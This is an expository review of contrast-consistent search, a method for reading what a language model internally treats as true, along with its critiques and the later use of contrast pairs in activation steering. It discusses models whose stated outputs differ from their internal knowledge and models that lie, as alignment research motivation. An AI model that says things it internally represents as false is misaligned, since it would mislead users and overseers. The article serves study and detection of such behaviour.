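# Contrast pairs after contrast-consistent search: their later use in reading and steering language models

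## Contrast pairs and contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for working out, without an answer key, which statements a language model internally treats as true. A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that CCS picks up whatever feature is most prominent inside the model, which need not be knowledge. Researchers who adjust the behaviour of models still rely on one part of CCS, the contrast pair (two texts that are alike except for one chosen difference), and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls the use of such pairs "a standard and widely adopted practice". This could mean that the pairs were the valuable part of CCS, that the later methods succeed for reasons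 of their own, or that CCS and the later methods both descend from older work.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Any meaning these numbers have comes from training, not from engineers. An activation can also be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and most of the methods that follow use the geometry of that space.

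A direction is a line in activation space along which some property of the text varies. For example, if the activations of film reviews fall further along a certain line the more favourable the reviews are, a researcher can estimate the sentiment of a new review by measuring how far along the line its activation falls. This takes one multiplication for each number in the activation, and a sum. A large family of methods assumes that models store properties such as sentiment or refusal as directions. This is a hypothesis, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) presents it as one.

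A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, measures the position along one direction and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers normally train a probe on labels from outside the model, such as whether each statement is true or false, usually with logistic regression. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the line along which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the line at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The top line could reflect truth, topic, or text length, for example, and PCA provides no way to tell which.

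Probes only read a model's activations, while steering changes what the model does by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. The activation x becomes x + αd, where d is the steering vector and α sets the strength. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets out a common way to compute d. Each prompt has two responses, one showing a behaviour and one not. The researcher subtracts the activation of the second response from that of the first and averages the differences over all the prompts. This method needs labels for which response shows the behaviour, whereas CCS was an attempt to do without labels.

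### Why do without labels

Contrast-consistent search was motivated by a concern about models that did not exist in 2022. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge ..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a post that accompanied the paper, Burns (2022) imagines a language model that has learned to predict news articles from their dates so well that it can predict future ones, and so holds information that no human has. Developers could train it on human feedback to output only what evaluators believe to be true, but evaluators could not assess complicated claims based on that information. The model would either output only claims humans can check, leaving most of what it has learned unused, or output falsehoods that the evaluators miss. Burns wanted a way to recover what a model "knows" or "believes" when humans cannot check the answer.

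Nobody can supply labels for questions that humans cannot answer. An unsupervised method uses no labels, so it runs the same way on these questions as on ones humans can answer. Burns argued that success on the answerable questions may therefore be meaningful evidence about the others. The problem is a version of what the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, had called eliciting latent knowledge. That group asked for a solution that would hold in the worst case, while Burns was content with one that works on real models.

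Burns argues that this should be possible because tracking truth helps a language model predict text. A model that has just read several true sentences should predict that the next one will be true as well. Useful features in neural networks often lie along directions, so truth may too, but there are thousands of directions to choose from. To pick out the one for truth, Burns and colleagues used the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false. They built CCS on the assumption that few other features inside a model behave this way, which Farquhar and colleagues later challenged.

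### How the method works

To make a contrast pair from the question "Are cats mammals?", a researcher writes two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researcher does the same for every other question in the set. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. Other tasks can be turned into pairs in the same way. The texts about a film review can end in "positive" and "negative", and those about a story with two possible endings can end in "choice 1" and "choice 2".

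The researcher runs both texts through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and records the activation at the last token of each. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer. The two activations differ systematically because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. The Yes/No difference is the same in every pair and any classifier would find it easily, but it carries no information about which answer is correct. CCS removes it by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same for the "No" texts with their own average. The two groups then have the same centre and no longer form separate clusters.

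Suppose, as a simplification, that the activation of a "Yes" text is the sum of three parts: one for the content of the question, one that is identical for every "Yes", and one that equals +t when the text is true and −t when it is false. If "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, the +t and −t cancel in the average, so subtracting the average removes the part shared by every "Yes" and keeps the part that depends on truth. If "Yes" were always right, the average would contain all of t, and the subtraction would remove both parts. The subtraction therefore works only if the right answers are roughly balanced between "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues did balance their datasets, which requires knowing the answers.

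Next comes a linear probe,

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b),

where φ(x) is the centred activation, θ the direction, b a constant, and σ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Ordinary training would adjust θ and b until p agreed with the labels. CCS instead adjusts them until the two outputs for a pair behave as the probabilities of a statement and its negation ought to. Two penalties do the work:

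consistency term = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence term = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The CCS loss, which training tries to minimize, is the sum of these two terms averaged over all pairs. Working out a few values by hand makes the purpose of each term easier to see.

| Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
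| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe could output 0.5 for every text and score perfectly without learning anything. The confidence term prevents this by penalizing pairs in which neither output is close to 0. The consistency term in turn gives the full penalty of 1 to a probe that outputs 0 for both a statement and its negation, which the confidence term alone would not penalize. The row with 0.4 reflects an asymmetry in the formula. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, which makes 0.4 the best constant output instead of the expected 0.5. They corrected this in their own experiments.

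Geometrically, the consistency term favours a direction θ that excludes what the two texts share. Leaving b aside, the outputs sum to one exactly when θ·φ(x⁺) = −θ·φ(x⁻), so the sum of the two activations must have no component along θ. That sum contains everything the texts have in common, such as the subject of the question. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with only one of the two terms, using Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, and five datasets on which CCS does well. With only the confidence term, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. The confidence term could work alone because their probe had no constant b, and on centred activations such a probe cannot output 0 for everything. With only the consistency term, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%, and it stayed low even when they blocked the all-0.5 solution by other means.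 So the confidence term must be doing more than keeping the probe away from 0.5. They attribute this to the term pushing the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, which in a set of contrast pairs often include the intended difference.

Training starts from a random direction and lowers the loss step by step. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that again needs no labels. To answer a question, CCS then averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

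½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

If the probe gives 0.8 to the "Yes" text and 0.3 to the "No" text, the two estimates for "Yes" are 0.8 and 0.7 (1 − 0.3). Their average is 0.75, so the answer is "Yes". It would be rash to treat this average as a degree of belief. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) still use CCS to compare how models encode harmful and harmless statements, but they caution in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* that such scores are not probabilities in the classical sense.

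### Which side is true

The first two rows of the table have the same loss because a probe that gives high numbers to true statements satisfies the two terms exactly as well as one that gives high numbers to false statements. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns one probe into the other. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but it does not identify which group is true.

Burns and colleagues describe a way, in principle, to tell which group contains the false statements. If two statements from different groups are joined with "and", the combined statement is false because one of the two is false, so the group it is placed in must be the false one. They did not use this method in their evaluations. For simplicity, they computed accuracy on the test questions under both ways of labelling the groups and reported the higher figure.

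That choice uses one bit of information from the test labels and prevents any probe from scoring below 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured how much the rule can inflate a probe's accuracy by scoring untrained random directions the same way. On some easy datasets, they averaged 75%. Burns replied that a rise from 75% to 95% would still cut the errors to a fifth, and doubted that random directions do so well for most models and datasets. Both points seem fair. The accuracies below are real, but 50% is the wrong baseline for them.

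### The headline results

Burns and colleagues tested six models. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 read a text with one network and write an answer with another, GPT-J predicts the next token, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned by filling in masked words. The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of articles, whether one sentence follows from another, the more likely ending of a story, questions about a passage, and everyday physical reasoning. They used 1,000 examples from each dataset, except for one that had only 500, with 60% for training and 40% for testing. They averaged the results over about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

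The two main comparisons were zero-shot prompting and logistic regression. Zero-shot prompting asks the model the question and takes whichever answer it rates as more probable. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so this baseline was calibrated by moving the threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side, which raised accuracy by about four points on average. Logistic regression was trained on the same activations with the correct labels and was treated as a ceiling.

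| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Ceiling, with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. Among the other five models, CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 4.0 points, about a quarter of the distance to the ceiling. T5 accounts for well over half of that gain, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than calibrated zero-shot. On GPT-J, the model in the table most like today's chatbots in design, CCS reached only 61.7%, while a probe trained with labels reached 78.1%, so the activations contained information that CCS mostly missed. Burns conceded that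 the method seemed less consistent on models of this type, for reasons he and his coauthors did not understand well. CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

Readers in 2022 were perhaps less impressed by the four-point gain than by the fact that a search without labels worked at all. Other results in the paper suggested that the search was finding something general. A probe that CCS had fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, slightly better than probes fitted to each task separately. Another test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. The test placed the candidate answer in the middle of the prompt, so the output at the final token should carry little information about that answer. CCS still classified Amazon reviews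 with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot reading of that output. A simpler method, PCA on the same contrast pairs, did almost as well as CCS.

### The misleading prefix

None of this tests the case that motivated the work, in which a model's output is false but its internal state holds the right answer. Burns and colleagues approximated that case by putting a series of absurd questions and answers before each prompt. The answers include claims that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that telescopes work through beams emitted by the eye. A model that imitates its context should then answer wrongly even if it "knows" better.

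Accuracy barely changed for most of the models. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy, however, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. On its face, this is the pattern one would hope for, in which the output is misled but the internal representation is unaffected.

Burns and colleagues doubted that interpretation. The model behaved much the same when they filled the prefix with correct answers, so the falsehoods may have had little to do with the drop. The prefix may just have been unlike anything in UnifiedQA's training data. They also listed the tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability on film reviews. The top two were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix, but many of the top tokens were numbers when it was added, apparently because several answers in the prefix were numbers. They took this as some evidence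 that the model was imitating its context in a meaningful way. It seems at least as likely that the model was no longer doing the task, which differs from giving a false answer while still representing the true one.

The result also depends on which part of the network CCS is applied to. The 83.8% comes from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the text. When CCS was applied to the decoder, which writes the answer, the prefix lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's output. The paper concluded that earlier stages are less tied to what the model ends up writing. This is plausible, but someone without labels would have had to choose the right stage in advance.

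Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable setup. Burns added that the results do not show that CCS can separate what a model believes from what a human would say. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 had features corresponding very roughly to "what a human would say is true", and that only far more capable models might also represent what they themselves believe. All ten datasets consist of questions that people had already answered, and on these the two features would mostly match.

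## Why contrast-consistent search does not reliably find knowledge

In the month the CCS paper came out, Huben (2022) objected in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* that accuracy measures agreement with the right answers, which is the same as finding latent knowledge only if the model knows all of them. Nobody could measure a model's knowledge directly, so the case for CCS rested on the argument that few features besides truth take opposite values on a statement and its negation. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues at Google proved that the CCS loss does not favor truth.

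### Any yes/no feature satisfies the loss

Take any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be whether the correct answer is "Yes", but it could also be whether the question contains an even number of letters. According to Theorem 1, some probe has zero CCS loss and gives exactly h as its answers. That probe outputs h(q) for the "Yes" text of question q and 1 − h(q) for the "No" text. Substituting these into the two terms gives:

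consistency term = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence term = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The second line holds because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0. The average that CCS uses as its answer is ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))], which is h(q) again. A probe that counts letters therefore gets the same perfect score as a probe for truth. (The sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only come very close to zero loss.)

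The proof is short because the loss constrains little. It pushes the two outputs within a pair towards opposite values, but it doesn't restrict which text gets the high value for each question.

Theorem 2 covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any yes/no feature, a second probe exists that has the same loss and gives the feature as its answers. The second probe keeps the first probe's outputs wherever the first probe's answer matches the feature, and replaces each output p with 1 − p everywhere else. For example, if the first probe gives 0.8 to the "Yes" text and 0.3 to the "No" text but the feature is "No", the second gives 0.2 and 0.7, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The consistency term is 0.01 for both probes. The original confidence term would drop from 0.09 to 0.04, so the theorem uses the corrected formula. That formula squares the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺)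 and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.04 for both probes.

Both theorems concern which probes exist. A linear probe reads a single direction, so it may be unable to express a given feature, and even if it can, training may not find the probe that does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both points. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimization algorithm, and the researchers know of no reason why these factors should favour knowledge.

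Restricting CCS to linear probes also does less to prevent overfitting than one might hope. A linear probe can generally fit almost any pattern of answers to the training questions, because each GPT-J activation has 4,096 numbers and each dataset has at most 600 training questions. Most of these patterns would be useless on new questions. Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports signs of such overfitting. On test questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. The probes often rated both texts of a pair as true, or both as false, although CCS was supposed to work through consistency. They still reached high accuracy because they tended to be more confident on the text they got right.

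Burns replied that the gap between training and test matters little for a method without labels, because researchers can always include the questions of interest in the training set. That is true, but the probe has the most freedom to fit an arbitrary pattern on the questions it was trained on.

### Distractors planted in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS picks up irrelevant features in practice. They used three models: Chinchilla-70B, which predicts the next token; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one containing a distractor. For comparison, they ran PCA and k-means, which groups points around shared centres, on the differences between the activations in each pair.

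One experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so the probes must have been detecting how that word combines with the answer. A plot of the activations still showed a separation by sentiment, but it was less prominent.

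The effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, the correct choice stayed more prominent than the added word in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and k-means mostly found the correct choice. T5-FLAN-XXL was generally less affected, though some CCS runs on it still learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed".

Another experiment replaced "Banana" with a distractor that could plausibly occur in real data. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews, and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." A sentence after each review gives Alice's opinion, which is randomly positive or negative. On Chinchilla, all three methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This also held at other layers. The effect appeared with one mention of the opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but took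 several mentions in T5-FLAN-XXL.

CCS may have found what Alice believes, but the results also fit another explanation. Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probe may only register whether the "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the one at the end of the text. Giving Alice's opinion a lot of weight would also help a model predict the text, since everyone in the prompt supposedly copies it. The experiment is strong evidence that CCS follows whatever is prominent, but weaker evidence that it confuses a character's beliefs with the model's own.

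A third experiment rules out word matching as an explanation, because Alice gives no opinion on the test passage. The prompt contains three worked examples in which Alice picks the topic of a passage from two choices. In the ordinary version, all of Alice's answers are correct. In the modified version, Alice answers wrongly whenever the correct topic is "company", and the prompt explains that this is because Alice is an anti-capitalist. Half of the test passages were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answer Alice would give for these passages, while doing well on the other topics. The other runs gave the correct topic, even though all the runs differed only in their random starting points. Burns and colleagues would have kept the run with the lowest loss, but given Theorem 1, there is no reason in principle to expect that run to be a correct one.

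PCA and k-means mostly classified passages by their correct topic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these methods are still vulnerable, because the activations formed four clusters that a method could divide by either the correct answer or Alice's answer. This shows that the methods could pick out Alice's answer, but in this experiment they mostly did not. The other two models add little evidence. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate with both prompts, and on T5-11B CCS seemed to learn mainly whether a passage was about a company, regardless of Alice's opinion of companies.

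Another difficulty with the design is that each text ends by reporting which choice "Alice says", so a probe that follows Alice might be tracking whether that report is true. Of the experiments, this one is the closest to the original worry about simulated speakers, but it is also the hardest to interpret.

The last of these experiments had no distractor. Farquhar and colleagues tried three wordings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first only asks whether a given answer is true, the second begins with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributes that instruction to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the plain wording gave poor accuracy and the other two did better, especially with PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and T5-11B was mostly at chance. Farquhar and colleagues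 argue that such instructions should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. A user without labels cannot check which wording worked, which weakens the possible reply that the instruction makes truth more prominent in the activations and that a sensible user would choose it.

### Negations and unbalanced answers

CCS can also fail on ordinary data, without planted words or anti-capitalist characters. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) paired simple factual sentences with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and ran CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b. These pairs fit the idea behind CCS very closely. The probes reached very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%.

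| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

Only about half of the plain sentences are true, so an average output of 0.97 or more means the probe rated nearly all of them as true. At layers 60 and 56, it had learned to detect negation. At layer 52, it reached a low loss in some other way, but was no better at distinguishing true sentences from false ones.

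Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to stop the probe from merely detecting whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No", but Huben had described how this could fail. Imagine a feature that is +1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", except that the sign is wrong in one text out of a hundred. The average over the "Yes" texts is 0.98, so after subtraction 99% of them have the value +0.02 and the rest −1.98. Likewise, 99% of the "No" texts have the value −0.02. The two averages are now equal, but the sign still matches the ending 99% of the time, and a probe with large enough weights can turn the small gap into confident, opposite outputs. Burns replied by email that the method did not seem to find such features in practice, which satisfied Huben at the time.

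Levinstein and Herrmann's figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 units, which is more flexible than a linear probe and can use more of the information that remains after the subtraction. But they report that accuracy stayed low across the methods and settings they tried. They expect that a more sophisticated normalization would hide the negation better, but they doubt that this would make the approach work, for a reason unrelated to grammar.

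The probabilities of any proposition and its negation sum to one. This rule holds for "this sentence is true", but it holds equally for "this sentence is true and commonly believed", whose negation is "this sentence is false or not commonly believed". Adding the other laws of probability would exclude some unwanted properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it would not come close to leaving truth as the only candidate. Theorem 1 shows that even absurd features pass the test CCS uses, while this argument shows that a stricter test of coherence would still admit sensible features that differ from truth.

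Labels do not remove the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labelled statements, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. When trained on other subjects, these probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions of the facts, accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Training on the original facts and some negated statements about companies raised it to only 53% to 60%. The labelled probes had probably learned something like "true and contains no negation", which fits the training data well. With labels, though, a researcher can at least add the missing cases and measure the improvement.

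CCS also depends on the balance of labels, because the same subtraction weakens the truth signal when one answer is right more often than the other. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* examines how much imbalance is harmful. In the simplified model with +t and −t, the two texts of a pair differ by 2t. If "Yes" is right for 80% of the questions, subtracting the averages shrinks this difference to 0.8t for those questions, and at 90% to 0.4t. The smaller the difference, the more easily other variation in the activations reverses its sign.

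*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS worked surprisingly well under some label imbalance. Performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Many researchers could accept this limitation on ordinary data, but the questions that matter most for safety may be far more imbalanced. If someone asks whether each plan a model proposes would be catastrophic for humanity, the right answer should nearly always be "No". Balancing such a set would require knowing which plans are catastrophic.

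### How many features resemble truth

In the post that accompanied the paper, Burns predicted that a model will consistently represent only a few "truth-like" features, such as what a human would say and what the model itself believes. A model rarely needs to compute whether Bill Gates would agree with a sentence unless the prompt mentions him. If the features are few, researchers could list them by running CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a probe whose outputs are uncorrelated with those of the earlier probes. They could then test which probe tracks the model's own belief. For example, on questions that no human can answer, the probe for "what a human would say" should give probabilities near 50%, while the probe for a far more capable model's own belief should give confident answers.

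Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise. They argue that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that models can represent a great many features at once. Huben had made a similar point a year earlier, arguing that because language models are good at role-play, they might have hundreds of truth-like features that disagree in overlapping ways, and the majority need not be right. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, and wanted this tested. Burns's proposed check also seems to depend on people being unsure whenever they don't know the answer. Where people are confidently wrong, both features would give confident answers, and the check could not distinguish them.

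Roger came closest to counting how many accurate directions CCS can find. He ran CCS twenty times, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked as well. Roger concluded that singling out the right direction would require at least twenty bits of information, far more than the "small number" Burns had hoped for.

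Burns answered that twenty directions need not be twenty different features. If every true text had the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate would separate true from false perfectly. The coordinates would all be at right angles, yet they would carry the same information. Another of Roger's results supports this reading. Removing the single direction that runs from the average false text to the average true text reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels to about 50%, which Burns took to mean that there is functionally just one truth-like feature.

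I think Burns is right that the twenty directions don't show that there are many features. But the experiment could hardly have revealed many features even if they existed. Roger used datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate, and on these questions a probe for the truth and a probe for educated opinion would give nearly the same answers. Telling them apart requires questions on which they disagree, which the experiments with Alice tried to supply.

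### What failed and what did not

Consistency does not reliably identify knowledge. A probe can satisfy the CCS loss while tracking a final word, a character's opinion or the presence of a negation, and a user cannot tell from the loss which one it tracks. The probe's outputs are also a poor guide to how confident one should be in its answers. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) applied CCS to the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA on a set of yes/no questions. Accuracy was 97.8% on the decoder, where the outputs clustered around 0.5, but 52.3% on the encoder, where they looked far more confident.

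On ordinary data, CCS is on average modestly more accurate than random directions. Across five datasets and four sets of activations, Fry and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 71% for CCS, 64% for random directions and 87% for probes trained with labels. On GPT-Neo, a model that predicts the next token, CCS did slightly worse than random directions (55% against 56%). Roger found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each. So CCS often finds a property that many tasks share and that correlates with the right answer, but nobody has shown that this property is what the model believes.

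That is a serious gap for the purpose Burns had in mind. In *Discussion* (2023), a post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues estimated a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help to align AI systems, and a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not. The wider problem was still open in March 2026, when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues reported in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that they had found no technique that performed reliably on three realistic challenges.

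Farquhar and colleagues conclude that existing unsupervised methods are insufficient for discovering latent knowledge, but they do not reject contrast pairs themselves, writing that "constructing contrastive activations may still serve as a useful interpretability tool".

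## The case that the contrast pairs were the valuable part

In May 2023, the machine learning researcher Scott Emmons argued that CCS owes almost all of its accuracy to the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss. His evidence came from the CCS paper itself, where standard methods without the loss do nearly as well on the same pairs. Emmons had repeatedly heard researchers explain CCS in terms of its loss and had heard almost no mention of the pairs.

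### Two methods without the consistency loss

Burns and colleagues had tried two alternatives to CCS. Both begin by subtracting the centred activation of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text, which gives one difference for each question:

c = φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)

In the simplified model with +t and −t, the subtraction cancels the content of the question and leaves +2t if the right answer is "Yes" and −2t if it is "No". The differences fall at two points on opposite sides of zero, and the line through them is the truth direction. Real activations also vary in other ways, but as long as that variation is smaller than the effect of t, the line along which the differences vary most should be close to the truth direction. Without the subtraction, that line would more likely reflect the subject of the question.

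The first alternative finds this line with PCA. It takes the top component and sorts the questions by which side of zero their differences fall on. The second, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clumps, one on each side of zero. It minimizes this ratio:

(variance of values below zero + variance of values above zero) / variance of all values

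PCA favours features that a network stores in large numbers, even though the network could store the same features in small numbers and behave identically, provided later layers compensate. The ratio avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on scale. Neither method has a term that requires two probabilities to sum to one.

| Model | CCS (%) | PCA on differences (%) | Bimodal search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
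| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |
| Mean without T0 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |

These figures come from the revised version of the paper. Emmons quoted 69.2% for PCA and 69.8% for the bimodal search, with the same 71.2% for CCS, and described them as 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. With the revised figures, both methods reach more than 98% of CCS's accuracy.

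Those percentages make the alternatives look better than they should, since guessing alone would reach 70% of CCS's accuracy. A stricter comparison measures improvement over calibrated zero-shot prompting, which scored 67.2%. CCS improved on that by 4.0 points, PCA by 2.9 and the bimodal search by 3.0, so the alternatives achieved about three quarters of CCS's improvement.

T0's inflated zero-shot accuracy is a weaker reason to exclude it when comparing methods that all read the same activations. On T0, PCA scored 12.3 points below CCS. With T0 included, PCA trails CCS by an average of 2.9 points, while the bimodal search trails it by only 0.6. The top principal component is evidently not always the right one. But the bimodal search also has no consistency loss, so its result supports Emmons at least as well as PCA's does.

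The misleading prefix gives a similar result. On UnifiedQA, adding the prefix raised the bimodal search's accuracy from 80.0% to 83.4%, close to the 83.8% of CCS, while PCA's fell from 78.8% to 76.7%. A method without the CCS loss can therefore also be robust to the prefix on this model.

Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on very few pairs, and found that it sometimes did well with just one, though results varied a lot between datasets. A single pair barely constrains the probe, since almost any direction can separate two points. If the resulting probe still classifies other questions correctly, the difference between the two texts probably already points roughly towards the right answer. However, this experiment used the prompt wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each dataset, and finding that wording requires labels.

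### Where the remaining gap comes from

Emmons suspected that even the small remaining gap might have nothing to do with consistency. The CCS probe includes a constant b that training can adjust, while both alternatives divide the questions at zero, so CCS might simply be placing its dividing line better. Emmons proposed checking this by measuring only how well each method ranks the questions, which doesn't depend on where the line falls.

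The formula for CCS's answers counts against this explanation. CCS answers "Yes" when ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). The sigmoid function preserves order, so this is the same as

θ·φ(x⁺) + b > θ·φ(x⁻) + b

and b cancels, leaving θ·c > 0. The constant can influence which θ training finds, but it cannot move the dividing line. CCS therefore answers a question just as the alternatives do, by measuring where the difference between the two activations falls along one direction and checking the sign. The three methods differ only in how they choose the direction. This makes the comparison cleaner than Emmons supposed, and it also means that the choice of direction, which is the job of the loss, must account for whatever gap there is.

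### The consistency condition inside PCA

It may seem a coincidence that PCA, a technique more than a century old, nearly matches a loss designed around the logic of truth. Emmons offered an explanation, and credited the underlying algebra to another researcher, Nora Belrose. Let X be the position of a "Yes" text along some direction, and Y the position of the matching "No" text. PCA on the differences looks for the direction with the largest variance of X − Y. By the standard rule for the variance of a difference,

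Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and a covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

Var(X − Y) = E[X² + Y²] − 2E[XY] − (E[X] − E[Y])²

where E stands for the average over all pairs. Centring makes both E[X] and E[Y] zero, so the last term vanishes. The first term is large when the values lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The second is large when the two values in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A few values show how the terms behave:

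| "Yes" text (X) | "No" text (Y) | Confidence, X² + Y² | Consistency, −2XY | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

PCA maximizes the sum and CCS minimizes a loss, but they favour the same patterns. Both score a pair best when its values are confident and opposite, in either order, and poorly when its values are in the middle of the range or identical.

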